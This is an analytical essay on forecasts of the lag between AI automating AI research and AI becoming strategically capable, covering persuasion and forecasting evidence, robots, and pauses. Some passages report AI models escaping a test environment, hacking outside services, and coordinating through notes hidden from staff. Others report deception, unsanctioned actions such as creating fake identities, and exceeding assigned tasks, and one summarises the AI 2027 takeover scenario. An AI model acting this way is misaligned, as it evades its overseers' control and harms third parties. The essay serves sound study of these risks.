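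5. AI will therefore become capable in most fields only as people put it to work in them.

He takes the unevenness of today's AI as a sign that practice matters. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were nowhere near able to practise law and still lost at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. The company says an engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If skills carried over easily, AI companies wouldn't have to add them one at a time.

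Programming is an exception, because a program is itself text and people have put huge numbers of them on the internet. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An AI might predict every word of one of Robert Caro's political biographies and still not know how to become president. To show how much the missing records matter, Reed imagines teaching AI to program if the internet had never existed, and guesses that people would have had to put in tens of billions of hours of work to make up for it.

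The first of his two objections to simulation is that an AI shut in a data centre couldn't tell whether it was really improving. Even in programming, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automated graders accept. A test of how to become president would be a far worse guide, and an AI trained against it would learn how to pass the test rather than how to become president. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

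The other objection is that some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Customers often don't know what they would pay for a product until somebody offers it to them, so the answer isn't there for a simulator to use. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his moves, and the other players make his plans useless within about five minutes.

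In a very fast research cycle, AI would also have to learn about people from records rather than by dealing with them. The records might show how a senator answered a rival's offer, but not how he would have answered a better one. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr raised this reliance on records but doubted that it would hold AI back.

### An AI in 1940s Texas

Patel shares some of these doubts and put them to Greenblatt in their debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel's test is whether an AI could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson, the future president. To pass, it would have to find out who controlled the votes in each Texas county, whose promises they trusted, and what they wanted in return. People would have written down very little of this.

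Patel didn't think intelligence would be enough. He said a very bright university graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that someone who learns new fields quickly would do pretty well after some time to practise and talk to people. He thinks most fields are shallow enough for a good generalist to get going quickly.

Johnson's career gives some support to both of them. He ran for the Senate only twice in the 1940s, losing in 1941 and winning the 1948 primary run-off by 87 votes. With so little practice at Senate races, he must have carried over most of his skill from years of smaller dealings with voters, donors and other politicians, but those dealings were all with real people.

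Developers would instead train Greenblatt's AI in a huge variety of environments where it had to work out what was going on, manage limited resources and learn quickly from feedback, and where a mistake could leave it much worse off. It would reach Texas knowing little about it but with a lot of practice at learning. Greenblatt therefore accepts that AI needs practice, but he disagrees with Reed about whether practice at learning in one setting makes an AI quick to learn in another.

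His evidence comes from software. He estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a leading model given an hour with a very large code base could understand it about as well as a person could after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who had worked on it for two years. Earlier Claude models could match perhaps a day of human familiarity. Models are quickly getting better at learning unfamiliar subjects, but a code base is much easier to study than Texas politics. Everything that determines how a program behaves is there to read, and reading it doesn't change it. A county boss, however, may lie about his price, or raise it once he knows somebody is interested.

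### The case for a short lag

Greenblatt disputes the claim that every skill needs its own practice, mainly because AI has already improved at nearly everything. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said it was hard to name a mental task where models hadn't improved a lot between GPT-4 and Mythos, even among tasks that are hard to grade, such as writing essays. He also thinks Mythos's training environments were very different from the work people gave it, so much of its skill must have carried over.

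This shows that general progress in AI has raised many skills together, but not that training in research raises skill at politics. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, companies used more compute, collected better data and trained their models on many kinds of work. Any of these changes could have improved the essays.

Even if each skill needs separate training, automated researchers could provide it much faster than people do. Suppose strategy required 10,000 new training environments, each taking an engineer a week to build. One engineer would need about 200 years, but 10,000 automated engineers working at the same speed would need a week. Greenblatt says AI is already pretty good at building environments when it knows what they should contain. Reed would then object that nobody in the data centre knows what a good environment for winning Texas should reward.

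Greenblatt and Patel also disagree about how much human examples have mattered. Greenblatt guesses that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and that progress would have been much the same without the last couple of doublings in human expert data. He thinks training environments improved mainly because researchers learned what to build and used AI to build it. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of the world economy, but the economy would halt without it. He also pointed to a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize.

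Patel is right that a small share of spending can be essential. But the comparison with oil would at most show that AI needs some minimum supply of human examples, and Greenblatt is arguing about the effect of having more. We can't infer from either point how many examples AI would need for a field like politics, where companies have collected very few.

Greenblatt's forecast for the speed of AI progress could make the lag short even if only part of the skill carries over. At the median, he expects full automation of AI research to produce four or five years of progress in one year. He estimates that five years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-3 and Mythos. Mythos used a little over a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3, so researchers would need about eight years' worth of algorithmic improvements to make the same jump with fixed compute. If five more years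 of ordinary progress would be enough to make AI strategically capable, fully automated research might get there in about a year.

Whether skill at AI research carries over to strategic skill depends on what caused earlier AI progress. Between GPT-3 and Mythos, companies also learned from customers, bought examples from experts and found out which of their models disappointed people. Automated researchers could do five years' worth of work on algorithms in one year, but they would get only one year's experience of the outside world. Reed cites analyses that attribute most efficiency gains to better data rather than better algorithms. Greenblatt replies that much of the better data also came from research, because people learned how to select useful text from the internet data they already had.

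To tell whether an AI has really improved, Greenblatt suggests testing it on kinds of task its developers left out of training, and on real jobs lasting a few days. He thinks an AI that does well at unfamiliar tasks over a few days will probably do well over longer periods. Patel doubts this, noting that people at OpenAI found GPT-4.5 disappointing only after training it and trying it out. A test lasting a few days also can't show whether an AI's allies would still trust it after two years, which a politician has to care about.

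### Practice in the real world takes time

Suppose Reed is right that strategic skill has to come from real-world practice. The lag might still be short if AI needed little of it. What matters most is how many rounds of practice have to follow one another:

minimum practice time = number of successive rounds × length of a round

| Kind of practice | One round | Five rounds | Fifty rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
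| Asking a stranger for a favour | 1 day | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| Negotiating a contract | 1 month | 5 months | 4 years |
| Fighting an election | 2 years | 10 years | 100 years |

These lengths are only illustrative. Running many copies at once would let an AI learn more from each round. A thousand copies could advise a thousand local campaigns and pool what they learned, but they would still have to wait for election day. Faster learning would reduce the number of rounds. It is useless while an AI has no examples, as Reed argues, but becomes very valuable once the AI starts work and gets some.

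AI can also start practicing strategy before research parity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week. If companies can learn from enough of those conversations, and from AI agents at work in businesses, the lag after they automate research will be shorter. These sources would still provide little data on strategy, since few people let a chatbot run their company or campaign.

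Reed accepts that AI companies could get some data without waiting for other firms to adopt AI. The AI companies are their own customers for programming and some legal and marketing work. They could also build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. And if AI changes the work as it spreads, the data might soon be out of date.

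### Where the disagreement is about words

Reed and Greenblatt disagree partly because they use different endpoints. Reed denies that an AI isolated in a data centre would become superhuman at everything. Greenblatt's milestone is an AI that beats every human on the job, and he allows it to learn while it works. If an AI left the data centre in January, lost its first few negotiations in Texas and was outmanoeuvring Johnson by June, Reed could correctly say that it needed real-world experience, and Greenblatt could correctly say that it took less than a year. The lag would be the same length in both accounts.

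If Greenblatt expected the AI to win by June and Reed expected it to need several elections, their disagreement would be factual. They would disagree about how much skill carries over from research, or how many rounds of practice the AI would need to acquire the rest.

Reed's endpoint is also much broader than strategic capability. His examples of what isolated AI couldn't do include curing Alzheimer's disease, designing mosquito-sized drones, and managing a Fortune 500 company. Only the last is mostly strategy, so AI could be slow to do the others without lengthening the lag.

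Greenblatt argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI could transform the world by being very good at research on chips, robots and factories, even if its research skill didn't make it good at politics. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and Maxim guns, which would matter more than being able to charm Parliament. This may be true, but it doesn't bring forward the date when AI can match the best human politicians. Reed's argument also still applies, because an AI would need real factories to practise running them.

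### Persuasion

Persuasion is the part of strategic skill with the best evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

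| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---:|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their own earlier conversations, but they still did worse than the AI.

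The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. People were also swayed more by the number of factual claims than by the number of accurate ones. In a meeting with Johnson, where everyone speaks at human speed, the AI would probably lose much of this advantage. But even a tie with elite debaters would put it level with some of the best humans at arguing for a policy by text.

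In the fourth experiment, AI and 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 payment to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. Because people had to give up money to say yes, this is better evidence than a change on a rating scale.

The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A politician who needs a faction's support for two years has to keep winning it, often from people who have their own interests and advisers.

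An eight-week experiment gave much weaker results. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the researchers told one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

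The hidden campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Measured as support for a $1,500 monthly payment, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot seldom had a good chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. A passing mention was also much less persuasive than a full discussion. People whose earlier conversations had offered more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations had offered few, but they weren't any more persuaded.

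The researchers chose the topic, the instructions and the timing, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well an AI would plan its own campaign. After five weeks, only a third of the target group had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, and the share almost doubled in the remaining three weeks. The researchers, not the AI, did the strategic work of noticing that the campaign was reaching too few people and changing it. An AI that pushed harder might have persuaded more users or driven more of them away. Even this restrained version made people more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

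### Prediction

AI has probably caught up with skilled human forecasters, and quickly. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. It uses Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a gap of 0.017 points, about a year's progress, and projected that AI would close it in November 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had concluded that AI had probably closed the gap already.

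The human scores date from 2024, and the institute warns that its statistical method for comparing them with newer forecasts becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which employs many of the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. The objection is fair, although the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

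A live contest avoids this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and the new lead is far too small to rule out luck. Four professionals still beat every individual AI. The forecaster Robert de Neufville has changed his mind since 2025, when he thought that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, though he now works with a company that makes one of those agents.

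An AI can match superforecasters without predicting better than everyone else. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, reliably beat that price. At least 442 did worse than they would have by copying it.

Strategists also need to predict what would happen if they took a particular action. Johnson had to judge whether a senator would support a bill if Johnson offered him something, and whether the offer would be the reason. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional ("if") questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI had probably improved since then but was still worse than top superforecasters.

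Causes are even harder to establish, because the senators who received offers might already have been friendly. The institute is testing this with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which a politician can't do. Most public forecasting questions don't ask how a particular person will respond to an offer, and forecasters can fail badly when events have little precedent. According to Alexander, both human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

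### Games, negotiation and business

Good predictions don't guarantee good decisions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four leading models predicted all 104 matches and placed a virtual $100 bet on each. The models favoured the same result in 92% of matches, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Some of that range was probably luck, since chance alone would commonly move a bettor's return on 104 even-money bets by about 10 percentage points in either direction. None of the models predicted better than the betting market, and all four lost money when they bet against it.

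Epoch AI's EBR-bench provides more direct evidence on how well AI learns from practice. It tests whether a model gets better at the board game Earthborne Rangers over ten playthroughs. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially, and that they improved almost as much as people did.

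This is a problem for Reed's argument, because he doubts that researchers could develop good methods for learning on the job without varied real problems to test them on. Models that learn nearly as much as people from ten games can already do at least some of that learning. But Earthborne Rangers is a cooperative game with fixed rules. Reed loses at Twilight Imperium because the other players are trying to beat him, and Johnson's rivals would have been trying to beat Johnson.

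In 2022, Meta's AI Cicero played 40 online games against human opponents in Diplomacy, in which seven players make and break alliances through private messages. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its developers had trained it on more than 40,000 games that included the players' messages, the kind of record that Reed says is missing for most tasks. Cicero shows that AI can learn to negotiate from such records, but not that a model trained to do research could negotiate without them. A game of Diplomacy also ends within days or weeks, and a player who betrays an ally can start afresh in the next one.

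When an AI runs a business, its mistakes can build up. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and set prices, but it sold some goods below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and lost money. That model is now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do. But it shows how an AI that could write competent business advice could still run a business badly, as Reed would expect. Running a shop profitably for a month would also be much easier than managing a large company for years, which requires keeping good staff and responding to competitors who learn.

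### What would favour each side

The clearest evidence for a short lag would be an improvement in strategic skill that nobody had trained for. Suppose a company trained two versions of a model that differed only in how much practice they had at AI research. People could play a negotiation game against both versions, using a game invented after the training ended. If the version that was better at research also negotiated better, research skill would have carried over. If the two negotiated equally well, Reed's view would look stronger. Comparing one year's model with the next wouldn't settle the question, because companies change too many things at once.

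Patel and the student Jerry Han are working on an experiment that could show how much past progress depended on data. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they are training models with each year's best methods since 2019 on 2026 data, and with today's methods on each year's data. A large effect from data wouldn't be enough to prove Reed right, since Greenblatt expects most of the improvement to come from better selection of existing text. Reed's case would be stronger if the useful data turned out to be new records of people doing their work.

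How quickly models learn real jobs would be even more relevant. A company could put each new model in charge of similar small businesses and count how many months it took to match an experienced manager. If that fell from twelve months to three and then to one while developers added little business data, AI would be learning to learn, as Greenblatt expects. If each model did well only in industries where its developers had already collected records, the lag would depend on how fast they could collect more.

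How AI companies spend their money is weaker evidence. Reed suggests that they may take over one industry after another to get the data, and that firms with good records of their own work will be able to sell them at a high price. But a company whose AI was already good at running businesses would also want to own some. A better test would be for a company to keep a model from outside customers for a year while automated researchers improved it. If the model could then compete successfully in business or politics within weeks of its release, very little of its strategic skill could have come from deployment.

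## What outside software could lengthen or shorten the lag?

Models of takeoff simulate software research in some detail, but they mostly leave out factories, the money and authority that people give to AI, and deliberate slowdowns. Each of these could change the lag by years. Some affect AI's capabilities, and others affect only what it gets to do with them.

### Robots and factories

If the lag ends at parity in AI production, ending it will take robots as well as better software. AI has to be worth more than people in mines, chip factories and power plants, and somebody has to build the robots it will work with there.

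Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder used American government tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which all the industries in such a table can grow together if they reinvest their output. In this calculation, with robots doing all the work, physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

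Today's economy can't grow like this because extra factories would have no workers. People consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could also build the robots to staff its factories. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

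Growth would start more slowly, because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's simulation, total economic output takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. Binder also starts counting late, when AI can already do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, which is closer to TED-AI than to research parity.

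Binder assumes that technology never improves, so the true rate could be much higher. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. A hundredfold expansion takes about 6.6 doublings, or less than seven weeks at that rate and nearly seven years at Binder's. A forecaster who chooses an industrial endpoint therefore has to make assumptions about manufacturing technology that nobody has invented yet.

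Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that if automated research produces AI that learns from far less data, that AI could also learn robot operation, mining and semiconductor manufacturing. She expects these skills to be the easy part, so reaching parity in production would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Binder adds that an AI able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, must already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so what the machines can do is not the main obstacle.

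Tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down, is one reason to doubt this argument. Cotra and Lee discuss it in their debate on self-sufficient AI. If a chip factory depends on what its technicians know from experience, an AI that learns from little data would still need to get that data somewhere, perhaps by working beside them for a while. Even so, in *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thought in January that an AI population able to survive and grow without people was plausible within five to ten years.

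AI may not need robots and factories to be strategically capable, because it could pay or persuade people to do the physical work. *AI 2027* describes a superintelligence by the end of 2027 and a rapid build-up of robots and factories over the next two years. On AXRP, Lifland explained that the AI begins by directing people to build things. It waits until 2030 to get rid of them so that it can be sure of surviving alone. In the scenario, AI becomes the better strategist well before it has the factories to do without people. Unless the endpoint includes production, robots and factories add to what a strategically capable AI can do but aren't part of the capability itself.

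### Automated chip production

Physical production can also shorten the lag if AI uses it to make more and better chips. More chips increase capability directly by allowing more experiments and larger training runs. Lifland gave this, along with automation of the wider economy, as his main reason for expecting a faster takeoff than his model predicts. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead said that accounting for this effect would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely".

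The effect is much larger on long lags than on short ones. Suppose a company's AI needs ten more doublings of effective compute after research parity. If software efficiency and the supply of chips each double once a year, the lag is five years. Now suppose that after two years, automated design and manufacturing make the supply of chips double every six months. The company has four doublings by then and gets the other six at three a year, so the lag falls to four years. But if software efficiency had doubled every month, the company would have finished in about nine months, long before the extra chips arrived. This is why Lifland's adjustment mostly affected the slower takeoffs in his forecast.

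The extra chips could take more than two years. New designs have to be made in existing factories, and new factories take years to build. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation grows slowly at first, and prices of physical goods rise while investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Chip companies would bid against robot companies for some of the same equipment. Still, AI chips are a small part of the economy, so their supply could grow much faster than total output if investors wanted it to.

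### Money, authority and people

Because benwr's definition of a strategically superhuman agent requires resources as well as skill, people can bring the milestone forward or delay it without changing the AI. If a political party put a fairly ordinary AI in charge of its money, staff and advertising because consultants cost more, that AI would have real strategic influence, perhaps years before any AI was as good as the best human strategists. A far better AI that could only answer researchers' questions would have very little influence.

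Competition gives people a reason to delegate to AIs early. As Lifland described it on AXRP, the AIs in *AI 2027* end up deployed throughout their company and the government because they are so capable. People still formally approve decisions but have little real power. The United States and China both set up special zones where the robot economy can operate freely, because each fears losing to a rival that puts its AIs in charge first. This is only a scenario, but any company whose competitors were making faster and better decisions with AI would face similar pressure.

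So far, delegation has gone furthest in technical work. According to Fortune (2026), agents at OpenAI now handle much of the troubleshooting that research teams used to hold office hours for. The company says people still choose research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Binder notes that the United States has also restricted access to a model, temporarily putting export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

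Restrictions may not hold against a capable AI. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Before that, agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the AI Security Institute recorded in cyber tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including attempts to create fake online identities.

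These incidents show that AI can get some access that nobody meant to give it. But access to a server falls far short of a minister's authority or the loyalty of a large staff. An AI that stole money would still have to find people willing to work for it, and keep them after they learned that their employer was an AI.

Access mostly changes how a capability is used, but it can also affect the capability itself, because an AI with a real job can learn from the work and earn revenue that pays for more chips. Apart from these effects, a forecast of capability can ignore access, but a forecast of power has to include what companies, voters and governments will allow.

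### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which the group considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Anyone predicting when the milestones will actually arrive therefore has to account for the chance of a slowdown separately.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that the lag will be under a year if development goes as fast as possible, and a 25% chance that a slowdown will make the lag longer than a year. The overall chance of a lag under a year is then 0.75 × 60% = 45%. The median lag is therefore under a year in the forecast that assumes the fastest development, but over a year in the overall forecast, even though both rest on the same view of the technology.

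This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however long the fastest course would take, which may not be true. Very rapid progress could frighten governments into acting, or it could be over before they agree on what to do.

The effect of a pause also depends on its timing. A pause between the milestones lengthens the lag, while a pause before research parity delays its start and could shorten it if companies keep buying chips during the pause.

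### Delayed releases and delayed development

A company may hold back a finished model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help.

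Cancelling the release kept the model from customers, but the model already existed. If it had been the first strategically capable AI, the milestone would have arrived on schedule and the public would have found out later. A company could also keep using a shelved model for its own research, so its next model might not be late.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons, and that smaller training runs and other research continued. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) mentions another pause in September, after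 an agent escaped from a training environment.

Pauses this short would hardly change a lag of several years. OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% to the compute needed for the training it covers. If effective compute is growing tenfold a year, that is a one-time delay of about a month for a company.

Checks repeated for every model could matter more. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. If takeoff needs four generations of AI that each take six weeks to train, a four-week review of each would lengthen the lag from 24 weeks to 40. The same reviews would add only 6% to a five-year lag.

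### Proposals to pause, and what rivals would do

Some people want to slow development by much more than this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework that could slow AI development. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, then an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher.

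In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments use such an agreement to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If most of that delay came after research parity, it would matter more to the length of the lag than almost any disagreement about software.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But a model could become a much better negotiator through later training or better tools without predicting text much better, so a limit based on perplexity might not delay strategic capability as much as intended.

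The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals would continue. While OpenAI was pausing in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Companies also worry about losing the lead to China. Binder makes the same objection to restricting robots, since a country that allowed them would soon have a much larger industrial base than one that didn't.

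How much this weakens a pause depends on how far behind the rivals are. If they keep working at the same pace,

delay to the milestone = the shorter of the pause and the rivals' gap

In August, the AI Futures Project cited an estimate that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. If every American company paused for two years and Chinese companies didn't, the world would reach the milestone about seven months late. A pause by one American company would probably cause a shorter delay, because its American competitors are closer behind. The delay could be longer if the followers depend on copying the leader's methods, because they would have nothing new to copy during the pause. It could be shorter if they steal the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and maybe the model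 itself.

An agreement among all serious rivals could delay the milestone for as long as they all kept to it. They would need some way to check on each other, and Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

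## How long do forecasters expect the lag to be, and why do they differ?

Published estimates of the lag range from a few weeks to decades, but almost every one measures a different interval. The table below includes forecasts by individuals, by professional forecasters at FutureSearch, and by AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022. "Lag" means the forecaster estimated the interval itself. "Difference" means the median date of the later milestone minus that of the earlier one, which usually overstates the median lag.

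| Forecaster | Date | Starts at | Ends at | Estimate | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | 2.9 years | Median lag |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under a year | Lag, best guess |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Median lag |
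| FutureSearch (three people) | 2025 | SAR, older definition | Superintelligent AI researcher | 1 year | Median lag |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 1 to 3 years | Median lag, implied by his probabilities |
| Lifland | January 2026 | Automated Coder | TED-AI | About 2.5 years | Difference |
| Cotra | April 2026 | Research parity | Research supremacy | Up to 1 year | Lag |
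| Cotra | April 2026 | Research parity | Production parity | About 2.5 years | Difference |
| Greenblatt | January 2025 | AI multiplies research labour by 10 | AI could do nearly all remote work | 1.5 years | Median lag |
| Greenblatt | January 2025 | AI multiplies research labour by 10 | AI takeover is very plausible | 2 years | Median lag |
| Greenblatt | 2025–26 | Full research automation | AI exceeds people at everything | 0.25 to 4 years | Lag, range |
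| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Research parity | TED-AI | 3.5 years | Difference |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Research parity | TED-AI | 1.75 years | Median lag if parity comes before 2035 |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | Full research automation | AI beats all humans on the job | "Probably within a year" | Lag |
| A policy briefer | 2025–26 | Full or near-full research automation | Strategically superhuman agents | Weeks to months | Lag |
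| AI Impacts (738 researchers) | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines are vastly better at all professions | 2 to 30 years | Median lag, implied by median probabilities |

Only the policy briefer's estimate has strategic capability as its exact endpoint. In an online discussion, this person said they tell policymakers that full or near-full automation of AI research is likely between 2027 and 2029, and that strategically superhuman agents are likely to follow within weeks or months. The briefer gave no calculation for the lag of weeks or months.

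Cotra's two estimates come from one forecast on Planned Obsolescence. She expected research parity in early 2030, research supremacy within another year, and production parity in mid-2032.

### Greenblatt's estimates through time

Greenblatt first estimated the lag at two years, then at anywhere between three months and four years, and then at about a year. Much of the difference comes from changes in the start and end points he uses.

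In January 2025, he estimated a two-year lag, starting when AI makes AI research labour ten times as productive as it would be with only the AI systems of January 2023. For this to count, credible people at AI companies would have to judge that AI helped as much as making every human employee work ten times as fast. He gave this a 50% chance of happening by January 2030. The lag ends with AI so capable that a takeover would be very plausible if nobody took countermeasures. This endpoint is close to strategically capable AI, but the starting point could come well before full automation, since people might still be directing the research.

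The starting point of the January 2025 forecast may already have passed. In Anthropic's informal polls in October 2026, staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast. If they were right, the forecast would put a plausible takeover around October 2028. But in August 2026 Greenblatt still didn't expect full research automation until 2030 or 2031. Either the staff greatly overestimated their uplift, or a tenfold uplift leaves more work to do than he thought in 2025.

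His range of three months to four years starts later, at full automation, and ends when AI exceeds people at everything. He based the range on psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence (knowledge and practised skill) and fluid intelligence (the ability to handle unfamiliar problems). He thinks today's AI makes up for weak fluid intelligence with very broad knowledge. Companies could train AI so heavily on research tasks that it automated AI research while still worse than people at learning new things. The lag would then be the time these automated researchers took to build an AI that learned as well as people do.

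Greenblatt thought automated research would probably produce AI with very high fluid intelligence, partly because AI's fluid intelligence was already rising and partly because large numbers of AI researchers as good as the best humans would probably find a method. A critic asked how AI could become better than human researchers without already having that fluid intelligence. Greenblatt replied that the argument wasn't circular, because more research of the current kind would probably be enough, and AI could do that research without very high fluid intelligence.

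In the same discussion, he guessed that full research automation was about six years away and that fluid intelligence at the level of top experts was about nine years away. He warned readers not to treat the three-year difference as his median lag.

By August 2026, he expected AI to beat all humans on the job "probably within a year" of full research automation. He also said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would be able to replace the host's video editors around the time it fully automated AI research. He therefore expects AI to be able to do much other work by the time the lag begins, but not yet harder jobs such as Texas politics.

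All of these estimates predate METR's November report on Anthropic. Greenblatt discussed the report with Cotra and helped with the modelling for her response to it. In April, Cotra forecast research supremacy around the start of 2031. In November, her naive extrapolation reached superintelligence within a year, on the condition that the acceleration compounds, so it doesn't simply replace her earlier forecast. It also brought the whole sequence forward, which doesn't necessarily shorten the interval between research parity and later milestones.

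### Surveys and interviews

AI Impacts asked its 2022 respondents to assume that machines would someday be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%, which implies a median lag between two and thirty years.

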